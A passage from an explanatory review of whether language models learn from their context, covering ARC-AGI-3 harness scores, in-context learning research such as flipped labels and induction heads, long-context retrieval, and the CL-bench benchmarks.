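| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Semi-private | Official | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

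Sol's 38.3 per cent does not show that it was better than Opus 5, because the two models played different games and the public ones were easier for Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, and admits that TNW had made it too. Under similar restrictions, Astra's score is 62.7 per cent, which is still eight times Sol's.

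TNW also points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. With reasoning switched off, there should be little of it to preserve, so preserved reasoning probably does not explain most of the gain. The main benefit probably comes from keeping a better record of the game. Effort made a large difference only in the Standard harness, where the score was 17.5 per cent at a low setting and 62.7 at the maximum, presumably because a model that has lost its record has more to work out at every turn.

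ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a different purpose for each of the two harnesses. The Standard harness gives a common basis for comparing companies, and ARC Prize expects a future general intelligence to succeed with it. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with features its developer designed for it. OpenAI recommends the Provider Adapter because its customers use the models this way. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, critics object that rival developers have no access to OpenAI's software.

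That objection is a good reason not to rank companies by the higher score, but it gives little reason to doubt that Astra can learn the rules of a new game. The adapter stores and summarises what happened, and nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that it supplies hints about the games. The people who set the baseline could also remember their earlier moves. The 99.9 per cent score is therefore better evidence of what Astra can learn when it has a working memory of the game, because the 62.7 per cent score also depends on how well it writes notes for itself.

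### Fewer actions than people

At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that even a model that solved the games would need much more exploration than a person, but it found that leading models generally need about as many actions as people once they understand how a game works.

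Astra's notes show part of how it does this. In one game, it recorded the turn, its coordinates, and that it was carrying nothing and facing west. In another, it wrote down the lengths of several mechanisms and the order in which to extend and retract them. Together the notes describe a state and how actions change it. This fits the usual definition of a world model, except that Astra wrote this one in its context during play, so it did not have to be in the weights beforehand. In a separate test with a code interpreter, Astra also wrote programs to simulate moving guards and check its predictions against the game.

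The 99.9 per cent run used actions efficiently but was expensive. It cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 per game before bonuses.

### Practice on similar games

Developers may have trained their models on similar games, which could explain the rise from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in under six months. Such games suit the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models, because a program can generate them and check whether the player has won. Anthropic has not explained the jump in Opus 5's score, but The Decoder names targeted training data and reinforcement learning as plausible causes.

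Memorised solutions are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the semi-private games are not published. They are not perfectly secret, though, since ARC Prize tests commercial models over the internet and the games pass through the companies' servers. Results on the public games deserve less trust. In *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash scores 96.42 after reading manuals that a GPT-5.6 agent had written about those games, so the test measured how well it followed rules rather than whether it could discover them.

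Liew (2026), in *Explore Before You Solve*, goes further and claims that strategies without any intelligence, such as repeating one action up to 200 times, work on every public game. These strategies may get past only the easiest parts, since Sol's score of only 13.3 per cent on the same set would be hard to explain if they completed whole games efficiently. Even so, Liew's claim is another reason to rely on the hidden games.

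Practice on similar games is harder to rule out. After playing thousands of them, a model might expect a shrinking bar to show how many moves it has left, or the object that responds to the arrow keys to be the player. These expectations are useful, and people who play video games have them too, but they would make success on ARC-AGI-3 a poor guide to how a model would cope with an unfamiliar laboratory instrument. ARC Prize says that Astra's result is not proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules, no randomness and definite goals. But Chollet told Fast Company in the spring, before the scores rose, that rapid improvement would be real progress towards general intelligence.

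Where Astra's skill at exploring came from matters less for the claims made in 2022. Training may have taught it how to explore, but it had to learn the rules of each hidden game from its own actions, and it did so with its weights unchanged. That is hard to reconcile with the view that such a network cannot form a new model of a world while in use.

Testing Astra and its contemporaries on AutumnBench could help show whether they have a general skill or have mostly practised one genre of game. AutumnBench comes from a different group, includes worlds with randomness, and tests knowledge that a player doesn't need to win. A model that had mainly practised ARC-like games should be much worse at detecting changed rules than at reaching a goal. Testers could also change one rule in a public game. A model relying on familiarity would keep acting on the old rule, while one that was learning from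 the game would soon abandon it. The most direct evidence would come from training two otherwise identical models, one with practice games and one without, and comparing them on hidden games, which only the developers could do.

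## Learning a pattern from examples in the prompt

In ARC-AGI-3, a model has to gather its own evidence about the rules. In-context learning is usually easier, because the prompt supplies the evidence as solved examples. Language models could already use such examples in 2022, but researchers disagreed about what the models were doing with them. A model that answers correctly after a few examples may have learned a new task from them, or only recognised one it knew from training.

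### Four versions of one prompt

Suppose a prompt contains four film reviews with labels, followed by a fifth review for the model to label. The table shows four ways of labelling the examples, and its last row gives the answer that follows from each.

| Review | True labels | Random labels | Flipped labels | Unrelated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A joy from start to finish | positive | negative | negative | bar |
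| I left after ten minutes | negative | negative | positive | foo |
| Warm and very funny | positive | positive | negative | bar |
| The jokes fall flat | negative | positive | positive | foo |
| New: I want my money back | negative | none | positive | foo |

True labels can't settle the dispute, because a model could ignore which label goes with which review, notice that the task is to judge reviews, and use its knowledge of English to answer "negative" for an angry one. Flipped labels are more informative, since a model that follows the examples will call the angry review "positive", while one that relies on its training will still call it "negative". With unrelated labels such as "foo", the model has to use the examples, because nothing in its training connects that word with an angry review.

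### Random and flipped labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave random labels to the 16 examples in each prompt and tested models on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They tested six models, the largest of which was GPT-3, and used each in two ways. Compared with correct labels, random labels mostly lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

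Other features of the examples mattered more. In most cases tested, replacing the example texts with random sentences from another source lowered performance by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. The model seemed to get the expected kind of text and answer from the examples, and the connection between them from its training. Min and colleagues concluded that language models don't learn new tasks from a prompt if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels, but do if it also includes adapting to the format and the range of answers.

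The small losses are partly misleading. Several of the models did little better than guessing on many of the datasets even with correct labels, so their scores had little room to fall. Some losses were also larger than the averages suggest, such as the nearly 14 points that the open model GPT-J lost on a set of financial sentences. And random labels contain no pattern, so even a model that was good at learning from examples would have to rely on what it had learned in training.

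Flipped labels do contain a pattern. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues flipped the labels in the examples but scored the answers against the true ones, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would score 0. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent, so it gave the flipped answer 77.5 per cent of the time. PaLM fell as low as 31 per cent. The original GPT-3 models never fell clearly below 50 per cent, the score for guessing. The two studies' results for GPT-3 are therefore consistent, and the ability to follow flipped labels appeared only in stronger models. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) also found that flipped labels usually lowered scores significantly in two families of open models, LLaMa and Falcon.

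Training a model to follow instructions had a mixed effect. Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained this way, never scored below chance even when every label was flipped, but it was better than PaLM at learning unrelated labels such as "foo" and "bar". The training seems to have made the model rely more on the usual meanings of words. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a person who saw angry reviews marked "positive" might also assume they were mislabeled.

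Wei and colleagues' hardest test removed language almost entirely. Each example was a list of 16 random numbers, labelled by whether a hidden formula gave a result above or below a threshold. The largest version of Codex, an OpenAI model trained on program code, beat guessing by 19 percentage points, while the smaller versions beat it by no more than 9. With 100 test questions, the margin of error is about 10 points, so only the largest model did clearly better than chance. That model can't have recognised a familiar formula, because the numbers were random and the prompt didn't say how the labels were chosen.

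### Learning an unseen function

A network can learn much more precisely from examples if its training requires it. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million weights on numbers alone. Each prompt used a new function of the form

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

with random coefficients w₁ to w₂₀. The prompt listed some inputs with their outputs, and the network had to predict the output for another input.

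With only two coefficients, the problem is easy to solve by hand. If f(1, 0) = 3 and f(0, 1) = −2, the coefficients are 3 and −2, so f(2, 1) = 4. With 20 coefficients, a solver needs 20 examples, after which the standard method, least squares, makes no error. The network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering 0 gives an error of 1.

Memorisation can't explain this accuracy. The training data included 32 million functions, but using the best match among them for each test function would still give an error of about 0.2. The learned method was not fully general, though. When Garg and colleagues tripled the size of the inputs, the error after 40 examples rose to 0.58.

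The experiment refutes the claim that a transformer with fixed weights can't learn a new relationship from its context. It doesn't show that ordinary language models do so, because this network was trained only to do that. Garg and colleagues left open whether ordinary models do.

### Gradient descent without changing the weights

One explanation of these results is that the network imitates gradient descent during a forward pass. Suppose a learner starts with all the coefficients at 0 and takes one step of size η to reduce its squared error on the examples. Its prediction for a new input x is then

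prediction = η · Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the inputs and outputs of the examples, and xᵢ · x is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A simplified form of self-attention can calculate this. It compares the new input with each example, multiplies the example's output by the similarity, and adds up the results. In the problem with two coefficients and η = 1, the new input (2, 1) has a similarity of 2 to the first example and 1 to the second. The prediction is 2 · 3 + 1 · (−2) = 4, which is correct.

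One step gives the exact answer here only because the two example inputs don't overlap. Other problems need more steps, which further layers could carry out. Garg and colleagues also compared their network with a method equivalent to one step, and the network did far better, so a single step can't be the whole explanation.

Wei and colleagues cite several studies from 2022 in which transformers carried out standard learning methods of this kind. *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (2023) extends the idea to problems where the network must first transform the inputs, and reports matching mechanisms in trained networks. But in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) say the evidence for gradient descent comes from "restricted regression settings". Labelling film reviews is a very different task,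 and a model could do it in another way.

### Induction heads

Researchers have identified one such means in models trained on text. The self-attention in each layer consists of several attention heads, each of which selects earlier tokens and copies information from them. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied heads that continue a repeated pattern. One of their examples is the opening of *Harry Potter*, in which the name "Dursleys" ends with the tokens "urs" and "leys". When the name appears a second time, two heads work together:

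1. A head in an early layer has copied information about the preceding token into each token's internal state. The state at the first "leys" therefore records that "urs" came before it.
2. When the network reaches "urs" again, an induction head in a later layer compares this token with those records. It finds the match at the first "leys".
3. The induction head copies "leys" forward, which makes it more probable as the next token.

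The general rule is that if A was followed by B earlier in the text, B becomes more probable after the next A. This works for any two tokens, even a random pair that never occurred together in training. It can also make predictions worse. The passage mentions "Mrs Dursley" twice before the first "Mrs Potter", so the model predicts "Potter" less well once induction heads have formed.

Induction heads form suddenly, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This advantage rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 on a logarithmic scale in the same period. An advantage of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th (e^0.4 ≈ 1.5).

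The two changes could have coincided by chance, so the team also tested whether induction heads cause in-context learning. One-layer networks can't form induction heads, because an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer, and these networks hardly learned from context. After a small change that gave every head direct access to the preceding token, one-layer networks learned from context too. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only networks eliminated almost all their in-context learning.

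Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlational evidence for large models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later removed the induction heads from somewhat larger models and tested how well the models predicted artificial sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, and one with 3 billion did much worse but still beat chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

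Some induction heads match by type as well as copying exactly, which helps because exact copying isn't enough to label a new review. Olsson and colleagues gave a model with 13 billion weights lines such as "July bird: 0", "January kiwi: 1", "purple snake: 2" and "blue pear: 3". The number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. On such problems, one induction head directed about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier lines of the right type, compared with the roughly 25 per cent expected if it ignored type. Copying the label from a similar example would be a simple way to learn a classification task. The team found only a few heads like this, so it is uncertain how much of a large model's learning they explain.

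### Compact representations of a task

Induction heads may not be the main mechanism for learning a task from examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared them with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. To find function-vector heads, researchers shuffle the labels in a prompt so that the examples no longer define the task. They then replace one head's output with its average output from correctly labelled prompts. If the right answer becomes more probable, that head carries information about the task.

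The two sets of heads overlap little, and function-vector heads lie slightly deeper in the network. Kapl and colleagues disabled each set in three language models based on a 3-billion-weight design. In all three, disabling function-vector heads did more damage to tasks with examples in the prompt, while disabling induction heads did more to reduce how much better the model predicted the 500th token than the 50th. In the one ordinary model, which didn't copy or reuse layers, disabling function-vector heads still hurt the prediction of later tokens more than disabling induction heads did. But the two may be connected, because many function-vector heads behave like induction heads earlier in training.

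Function vectors also fit Min and colleagues' suggestion that examples help a model find a task it already knows. Such a vector might be enough to identify a familiar task, such as judging reviews. It is harder to see how it could hold a complicated new rule, and the experiments with shuffled labels don't test whether it can.

Training can weaken in-context learning as well as create it. Kapl and colleagues trained small networks on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth to identify. When each character always had the same label, the networks first learned to use the examples, then gradually became worse at using examples of new characters as they memorised the labels in their weights. When the labels changed in every sequence, memorising them was useless, and accuracy from the examples approached 100 per cent.

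Ordinary text probably encourages in-context learning for a similar reason. A character's name may be rare in general but appear repeatedly in one story, so a model predicts it better from the context than from its weights. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) cites experiments by Chan and others in which this clustering affected whether in-context learning appeared.

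### A new rule on a hidden grid

The label experiments ask for one simple link between inputs and answers. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, set a stricter test. The model must work out a hidden arrangement of words and then use it to follow a new rule. The researchers place common, unrelated words at random on a grid, such as this one:

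| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | desk | river | coat |
| lamp | stone | fish | door |
| cloud | spoon | bread | ring |
| boot | tree | glass | drum |

The prompt contains a long random walk through the grid, but not the grid itself. Each word in the walk is followed by one of its neighbours on the grid, as in "desk stone lamp cloud spoon bread fish". The prompt then gives examples of a rule, such as apple → cloud and desk → spoon, and the model has to complete a new case, such as stone. The rule here is to move down two rows, so the answer is "tree". The model can't copy this pair from the walk, because "stone" never comes directly before "tree".

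Earlier work by Park and others had shown that a model's internal states come to reflect the grid during the walk. Lepori and colleagues confirmed this in three Gemma 3 models and one OLMo 2 model, all of them open. One of their measures is

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

where hᵢ is the average internal state for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. E falls as the states of neighbouring words become more alike. It generally fell as the walk grew longer, although some models later lost part of the pattern.

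The open models nevertheless reached only about 40 per cent on the 4-by-4 grid, both for this two-row rule and for a simpler one that moves down one row. For the simpler rule, choosing at random among the words that had appeared next to the given word would score 33 per cent. For the two-row rule, the prompt shows six of the eight possible cases. If those six are all different, they use 12 of the 16 words and the question uses another, which leaves three possible answers. Choosing among those at random would also score 33 per cent. Nobody knows whether the models used these shortcuts, but 40 per cent is only weak evidence that they used the grid.

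When the prompt instead listed every word with its coordinates, some of the same models scored more than 75 per cent, so they could work out the rule from the examples if they were given the grid in a convenient form. Longer walks didn't help, and neither did showing the models completed versions of the whole task first.

Lepori and colleagues also tested four reasoning models from 2025: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some did fairly well when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models scored close to the maximum when the prompt described the grid. When asked what structure a walk came from, they usually but not always mentioned a grid of the right size. They could get credit for that answer without placing any word correctly. Telling the models the grid's size and that the rule concerned positions improved their scores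 but didn't make them perfect.

A person with pencil and paper could solve the puzzle by listing each word's neighbours and fitting the lists together, starting from the corners, which have only two neighbours. Reasoning models can in principle do the same in a chain of thought. Gemini 2.5 Pro generally did worse when limited to 128 reasoning tokens, but Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did better with its reasoning switched off. Newer models may do much better. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, although that test let it choose its actions and keep notes.

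### Information a network encodes and information it can use

Lepori and colleagues call a representation deployable in a given context if it helps cause the model's response, and inert if it is readable but has no effect. The open models reliably continued a walk with a neighbouring word when they answered immediately. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens came before the answer, even though their internal states reflected the grid equally well in both cases.

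The network's internal states also reflected the grid less accurately when words from the walk reappeared in the rule examples. The information was still present at the earlier positions, but the network had not fully carried it over to where it was needed.

This is reasonable evidence that the models failed to use the grid, but it is less direct than the evidence from the Othello experiments, which edited the internal state. The internal states may also contain less of a map than they seem to. Self-attention mixes information from nearby tokens, so words that often appear side by side may have similar representations even if the network doesn't represent rows and columns. In that case, the models would lack a usable grid because they had never fully built one.

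Lepori and colleagues suggest that making the information available to earlier layers might help. The problem resembles that of combining two facts in one forward pass, where a network may find the first answer too late to look up the second. Writing the grid down would solve this part of the problem for a reasoning model, but the model would first have to reconstruct the grid correctly from the walk, which the reasoning models of 2025 could not do reliably.

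## Learning new knowledge from long documents

The prompt in the grid puzzle never described the grid, so the models had to reconstruct it. Manuals, laws and textbooks state their facts and rules explicitly, but a model still has to find the relevant ones among tens of thousands of words and apply them to a new case. Researchers could hardly test this in 2022, when an input window of 2,048 tokens held only a few pages.

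### Facts in the middle of a long prompt

After developers lengthened context windows, researchers tested whether models used all the text in them. The best-known study is *Lost in the Middle* (2023), by Nelson Liu and others. As *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) describes it, the group gave models a question and a set of documents, and varied where in the prompt the document with the answer appeared. In a second task, the models had to find the value paired with a given key in a long list. Every model's accuracy varied with the position of the information. Accuracy was highest when the information was near the beginning or end of the prompt and lowest when it was in the middle.

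The question and the documents stayed the same, so these models could read the relevant document but did not reliably use it in every position. Their training may explain this. *Lost in the Middle* cites Sun and others, who found that a longer context improves the prediction of only a few tokens. Using distant text therefore does little to reduce a network's loss when it is trained to predict the next token.

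*Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) proposes a similar cause and a remedy. The researchers hid passages of about 128 tokens in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens and wrote questions that required one or more of these passages. Further training on such questions greatly reduced the problem in Mistral-7B, an open model. The architecture did not change, which suggests that this weakness came from training.

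*HELMET* (2024) found a different pattern when it placed facts at six depths in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best with text near the end, but in long prompts they often found a fact in the middle more easily than one at the start.

### A language from one book

Finding a fact is only a small part of learning from a book. In 2023, Tanzer and others set the harder task of translating between English and Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. *Cartridges* (2025), which reuses the test, lists the materials as a grammar book, a word list and 375 pairs of sentences. In plain text, even the chapters that Tanzer and others considered most important come to about 100,000 tokens.

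"A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book" scored translations with chrF, which compares short runs of letters with those in a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The best language models scored 44.7 from Kalamang into English and 45.8 in the other direction. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5, with the grammar book in its context, translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same content. One learner is a weak basis for comparison, though, because people differ greatly in how well they learn languages.

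The models may not have learned much from the grammar itself. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) compared prompts containing the whole book, only its translated example sentences, or only the rest of the text, and found that almost all the improvement came from the examples. In one sentence from the paper, the model got "coconut leaves" mostly right only when given just the examples. With only the rest of the text, it got "one hundred" right but missed another word, and it did worst with the whole book.

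The Kalamang test is good evidence that a model can pick up words and sentence patterns from its context, but weak evidence that it can follow an explanation of grammar. Induction heads can copy patterns from example sentences, but a grammatical rule gives the model no pattern to copy. The human learner also had the examples and may have relied mostly on them. Results from newer models are harder to interpret because a Kalamang dictionary with example sentences is now online and may be in their training data.

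### Finding a sentence and applying a rule

A model may find the right sentence in a long document and still give the wrong answer. In an invented tenancy law, for example, Section 12 requires landlords to give 30 days' notice, but the definitions in Section 3 exclude public holidays from any count of days, and an appendix lists four holidays in March. A model that uses only Section 12 would get the end date wrong for a notice period that includes those holidays.

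If someone asks how much notice a landlord must give, the model can use the words "notice" and "landlord" to find section 12 and ignore everything else. Now suppose a landlord gives Mira notice on 3 March to leave by 5 April, and someone asks whether the notice is valid. The period is 33 days, so a model that reads only section 12 will say yes. But the four holidays don't count, which leaves 29 days, so the notice is invalid.

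The second question doesn't mention holidays, so the model has to look for an exception without being told that one exists, find it in a section with no obvious connection to the question, and combine it with two other passages. It also has to disregard what it has learned about real tenancy law, where holidays may count. A chain of thought can help the model combine the passages, but only if the model looks for the exception.

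### A test made of new documents

CL-bench, which Dou, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent and Fudan University published in February 2026, tests this kind of learning with 1,899 tasks across 500 contexts. (*Continual Learning Bench*, also shortened to CL-Bench, is a separate benchmark.) Experts created the contexts by inventing material, such as the legal system of a fictional country, by altering real material, or by using specialised and very recent sources. They spent about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. About half the tasks build on earlier ones in the same context.

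The table shows the four categories and the percentage of tasks solved.

| Category | Typical task | Tasks | Average input in tokens | Average of ten models | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | Decide a case under an invented law | 663 | 8,300 | 17.9 | 25.3 |
| Rule systems | Write code in a new programming language | 566 | 12,200 | 17.3 | 23.7 |
| Procedures | Solve a problem using a product manual | 471 | 8,500 | 18.5 | 23.8 |
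| Data and simulations | Work out the law behind some measurements | 199 | 16,700 | 11.8 | 18.1 |

GPT-5.1 solved the most tasks, 23.7 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1 per cent. The average across models was 17.2 per cent. When the researchers removed the contexts from 1,000 of the tasks, GPT-5.1 solved 0.9 per cent of them, so it could hardly ever succeed from memory or by guessing. But this check doesn't prove that the contexts teach anything new. For example, nobody can do a calculation from a table of measurements without the table, even if the method is well known.

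Dou and colleagues attribute the low scores in the last category to the difficulty of inferring laws from data, but their own breakdown makes this doubtful. Tasks with experimental data should require the most inference of this kind, yet GPT-5.1 solved 31.1 per cent of them and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 26.9 per cent, both above their overall scores. Observational data and simulated environments lowered the average. The category also includes a task without measurements, in which the user supplies an Ontario regulation on lifts and asks which corporation it keeps mentioning. Inputs in this category are also the longest.

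The results on legal tasks better fit the distinction between finding a rule and applying it. Every model solved more than 29 per cent of the tasks that mainly involved locating and applying explicit provisions. All did substantially worse at giving legal advice on a complicated situation, with a drop of more than 25 points for Qwen 3 Max.

### One task and its thirteen criteria

In one CL-bench task, the user supplies a table with the position of an electron at successive times and asks at what angle it entered a magnetic field. The electron moves in a spiral, and the field doesn't change its speed along the field's direction. The solver can therefore estimate the angle from the first two rows. In the first 1.43 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds, the electron moves along the z-axis at about 8.91 million metres per second and across it at about 4.54 million. The angle is

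θ = arctan(4.54 / 8.91) ≈ 27.0°

GPT-5.2 did this correctly and gave the right answer, but it failed the task because its answer did not meet all 13 criteria that experts had written. The table groups the criteria by what they require.

| Requirement | Criteria | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Name the angle and give its formula | 2 | Met |
| Calculate the speeds along the three axes | 3 | Met |
| Combine the two sideways speeds | 2 | Met |
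| State that the field points along the z-axis, and why | 1 | Missed |
| Give 27.0°, to three significant figures, with working | 3 | Met |
| State the units of the columns | 1 | Missed |
| Use the required notation for equations | 1 | Met |

The first miss is fair, because the instructions told the model to justify its values briefly, and it assumed the field's direction without giving a reason. The second is harsher, because although GPT-5.2 never explicitly said that the columns were in metres and seconds, it wrote its speeds in metres per second. A physics teacher might take off a mark for each omission, but would hardly conclude that the student couldn't do the problem.

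This task also requires little new knowledge. The data are new, but the physics is standard, and the model mostly had to learn from the context how to present the answer.

### How one miss fails a task

CL-bench tasks have 16.6 criteria on average, and one has 114. If the criteria are independent, the chances of meeting them multiply, as they do for the steps of a long calculation. A model with a 95 per cent chance of meeting each of 16 criteria would pass only 44 per cent of the time. The table shows how quickly the pass rate falls.

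| Chance of meeting each criterion | 5 criteria | 16 criteria | 50 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 85% | 61% |
| 95% | 77% | 44% | 8% |
| 90% | 59% | 19% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 33% | 3% | about 0 |

Real criteria aren't independent. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) reran GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning effort. It met 76 per cent of all criteria and passed 22.55 per cent of the tasks, whereas it would have passed about 1 per cent if the criteria were independent. The actual pass rate is higher partly because some tasks have few criteria, and partly because a model that misunderstands a document tends to fail several criteria at once, while one that understands it may meet them all.

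GPT-5.1 missed exactly one criterion in only 281 tasks, about a fifth of those it failed, although Zhong and colleagues describe most of the failures as near misses. Forgiving a single miss would raise its score to about 37 per cent. *ContextGuard* (2026) points out that a model can follow the main line of reasoning and still fail because of a few scattered requirements. But GPT-5.1 met an average of about 64 per cent of the criteria on the tasks it failed, which suggests that many answers had more serious faults than a missing unit.

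Dou and colleagues didn't measure how well people do on the test, partly because the experts who wrote the material can't take the test fairly and other people may lack the background to understand the material. A competent person who hadn't seen the criteria would probably also leave out a required detail fairly often, so a score of 23.7 per cent doesn't mean the model failed to learn from three documents in four.

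The grader is another source of uncertainty. GPT-5.1 marked all the answers, including its own. Two other models agreed with more than 90 per cent of its judgements, and people who checked 100 of them found more than 90 per cent correct. Even so, errors in several per cent of the judgements could noticeably change a score of around 20 per cent.

### Errors of content and errors of form

Dou and colleagues sorted the failures into overlapping types. GPT-5.1 ignored something in the context in 55.3 per cent of its failed answers, misused information from it in 61.5 per cent and broke a formatting rule in 35.3 per cent. Models with higher scores tended to ignore information less often, but they misused it about as often as weaker models.

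Zhong and colleagues classed 22.6 per cent of the criteria as tests of content and 55.4 per cent as tests of a local specification, meaning a rule about the form, procedure or checks that an answer needs. The rest were ambiguous. In one of their examples, a 40,000-token document explains how to log faults in a stream of events. A model can correctly identify a missing event number and still give a wrong answer if it doesn't write the exact warning that the document prescribes. More than three quarters of the local specifications can't be inferred from the user's question, but 95.5 per cent can be traced to the context.

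Such specifications accounted for 75.3 per cent of the single misses, and the study concludes that models fail largely because they overlook them. But the types listed in the study have a combined pass rate of about 77 per cent, almost the same as the rate for all criteria. Models therefore don't seem to find specifications much harder than facts. They miss more specifications mainly because CL-bench contains more of them.

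Zhong and colleagues tried twelve methods, including retrieving relevant passages and having the model review its draft, and none beat a plain prompt with the whole document by more than one point. All twelve scores are multiples of a third of a point, which suggests a sample of 300 tasks and a margin of error of about 5 points, so the study might have missed a small benefit.

A simple harness worked better. The model first lists every requirement it can find in the document, then writes an answer, checks it against the list and repairs it. This raised GPT-5.1's score from 22.55 to 28.14 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.14 to 22.31 per cent. The model also saw sample lists from other tasks, which may have taught it what graders usually look for, but that can't explain the whole gain. When the researchers gave the model lists that belonged to other tasks, scores fell below those from the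 plain prompt. The gain shows that GPT-5.1 could identify many requirements that it otherwise didn't act on.

### Group chats, notes and activity logs

The documents in CL-bench are mostly orderly. In April 2026, the Tencent and Fudan group published a companion test with messier material, *CL-bench Life* (2026). Its 405 tasks are based on group chats, personal notes, revision histories, game logs and similar records, with an average of 13.2 criteria per task. In one task, book club members plan a dinner in a long chat, changing the date and the restaurant as they go. The model has to work out the final plan, who is coming and who organised it.

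GPT-5.4 did best, solving 19.3 per cent of the tasks, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 17.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 16.9. The ten models averaged 13.8 per cent. Without the context, GPT-5.4 solved 1.7 per cent. These models are newer than those in the first study, but the tasks are different, so the lower scores don't show a decline.

Again, the pass rule has a large effect. If an answer needs to meet only 60 per cent of the criteria, GPT-5.4's score rises to about 77 per cent. The models rank in roughly the same order under either rule, so the strict rule is reasonable for comparing them, but it is a poor measure of how often an answer would be useful.

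Format matters less here than in CL-bench. Of the failed answers, 11 to 16 per cent broke a format rule, while 76 to 84 per cent misused information from the context. In group chats, the most common error was confusion about people's roles. In a chat between Alice, Brenda and Clara about users' questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro mistook Alice for the senior person because she had created the channel and set its rules, but Clara made the final decisions. The model found the relevant messages but drew the wrong conclusion from them.

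The hardest tasks used people's records of their own activities, such as workout logs from before and after an injury. No model solved more than 10.4 per cent of these tasks. The answers depend on gradual changes over many entries.

In CL-bench, most models scored about 25 to 35 per cent on contexts under 4,000 tokens, but only 5 to 10 per cent on those over 32,000. In CL-bench Life, GPT-5.4 had its best score, 23.1 per cent, on contexts over 32,000 tokens. A longer manual usually contains more rules to learn, while a longer activity log may just contain more of the same. The decline in CL-bench may therefore come from the extra rules, and not from the difficulty with using information in the middle of a long context that *Lost in the Middle* found.

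Repeated attempts helped, but on a sample of 50 tasks, the chance that at least one would succeed grew slowly after the eighth attempt. Results were also inconsistent. GPT-5.4's chance of succeeding on every attempt fell substantially as the number of attempts rose to four.

### Scores for newer models

Newer models haven't always done better. GPT-5.2 scored 18.1 per cent on CL-bench, 5.6 percentage points less than GPT-5.1. Dou and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 often failed to keep track of long contexts and broke rules that the material stated explicitly. On *CLBench-V*, a related test from July 2026 that adds images to the documents, the best of six models scored 0.2847 overall.

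Independent measurements would be useful, because Tencent both builds the tests and competes in them. Its model page, *Hy3 preview*, says both benchmarks are based on the company's own business scenarios. There is little sign that this gave its models an advantage, since Hy3 preview came fourth on CL-bench Life. Epoch AI reports results on its *CL-bench* page, but takes them from the public leaderboard and doesn't repeat the tests.

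The studies of CL-bench and CL-bench Life don't cover Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, which learned the rules of unfamiliar games far better than earlier models did. Those games reward a player for reaching a goal by any method, while CL-bench also requires the model to follow dozens of written instructions. Dou and colleagues suggest using criteria like theirs as rewards in training. If developers do this, scores could rise quickly, partly because models would learn to state their units and assumptions. Testers could score the criteria about content separately to find out whether models had also become better at learning from documents.

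## Improving over a sequence of tasks

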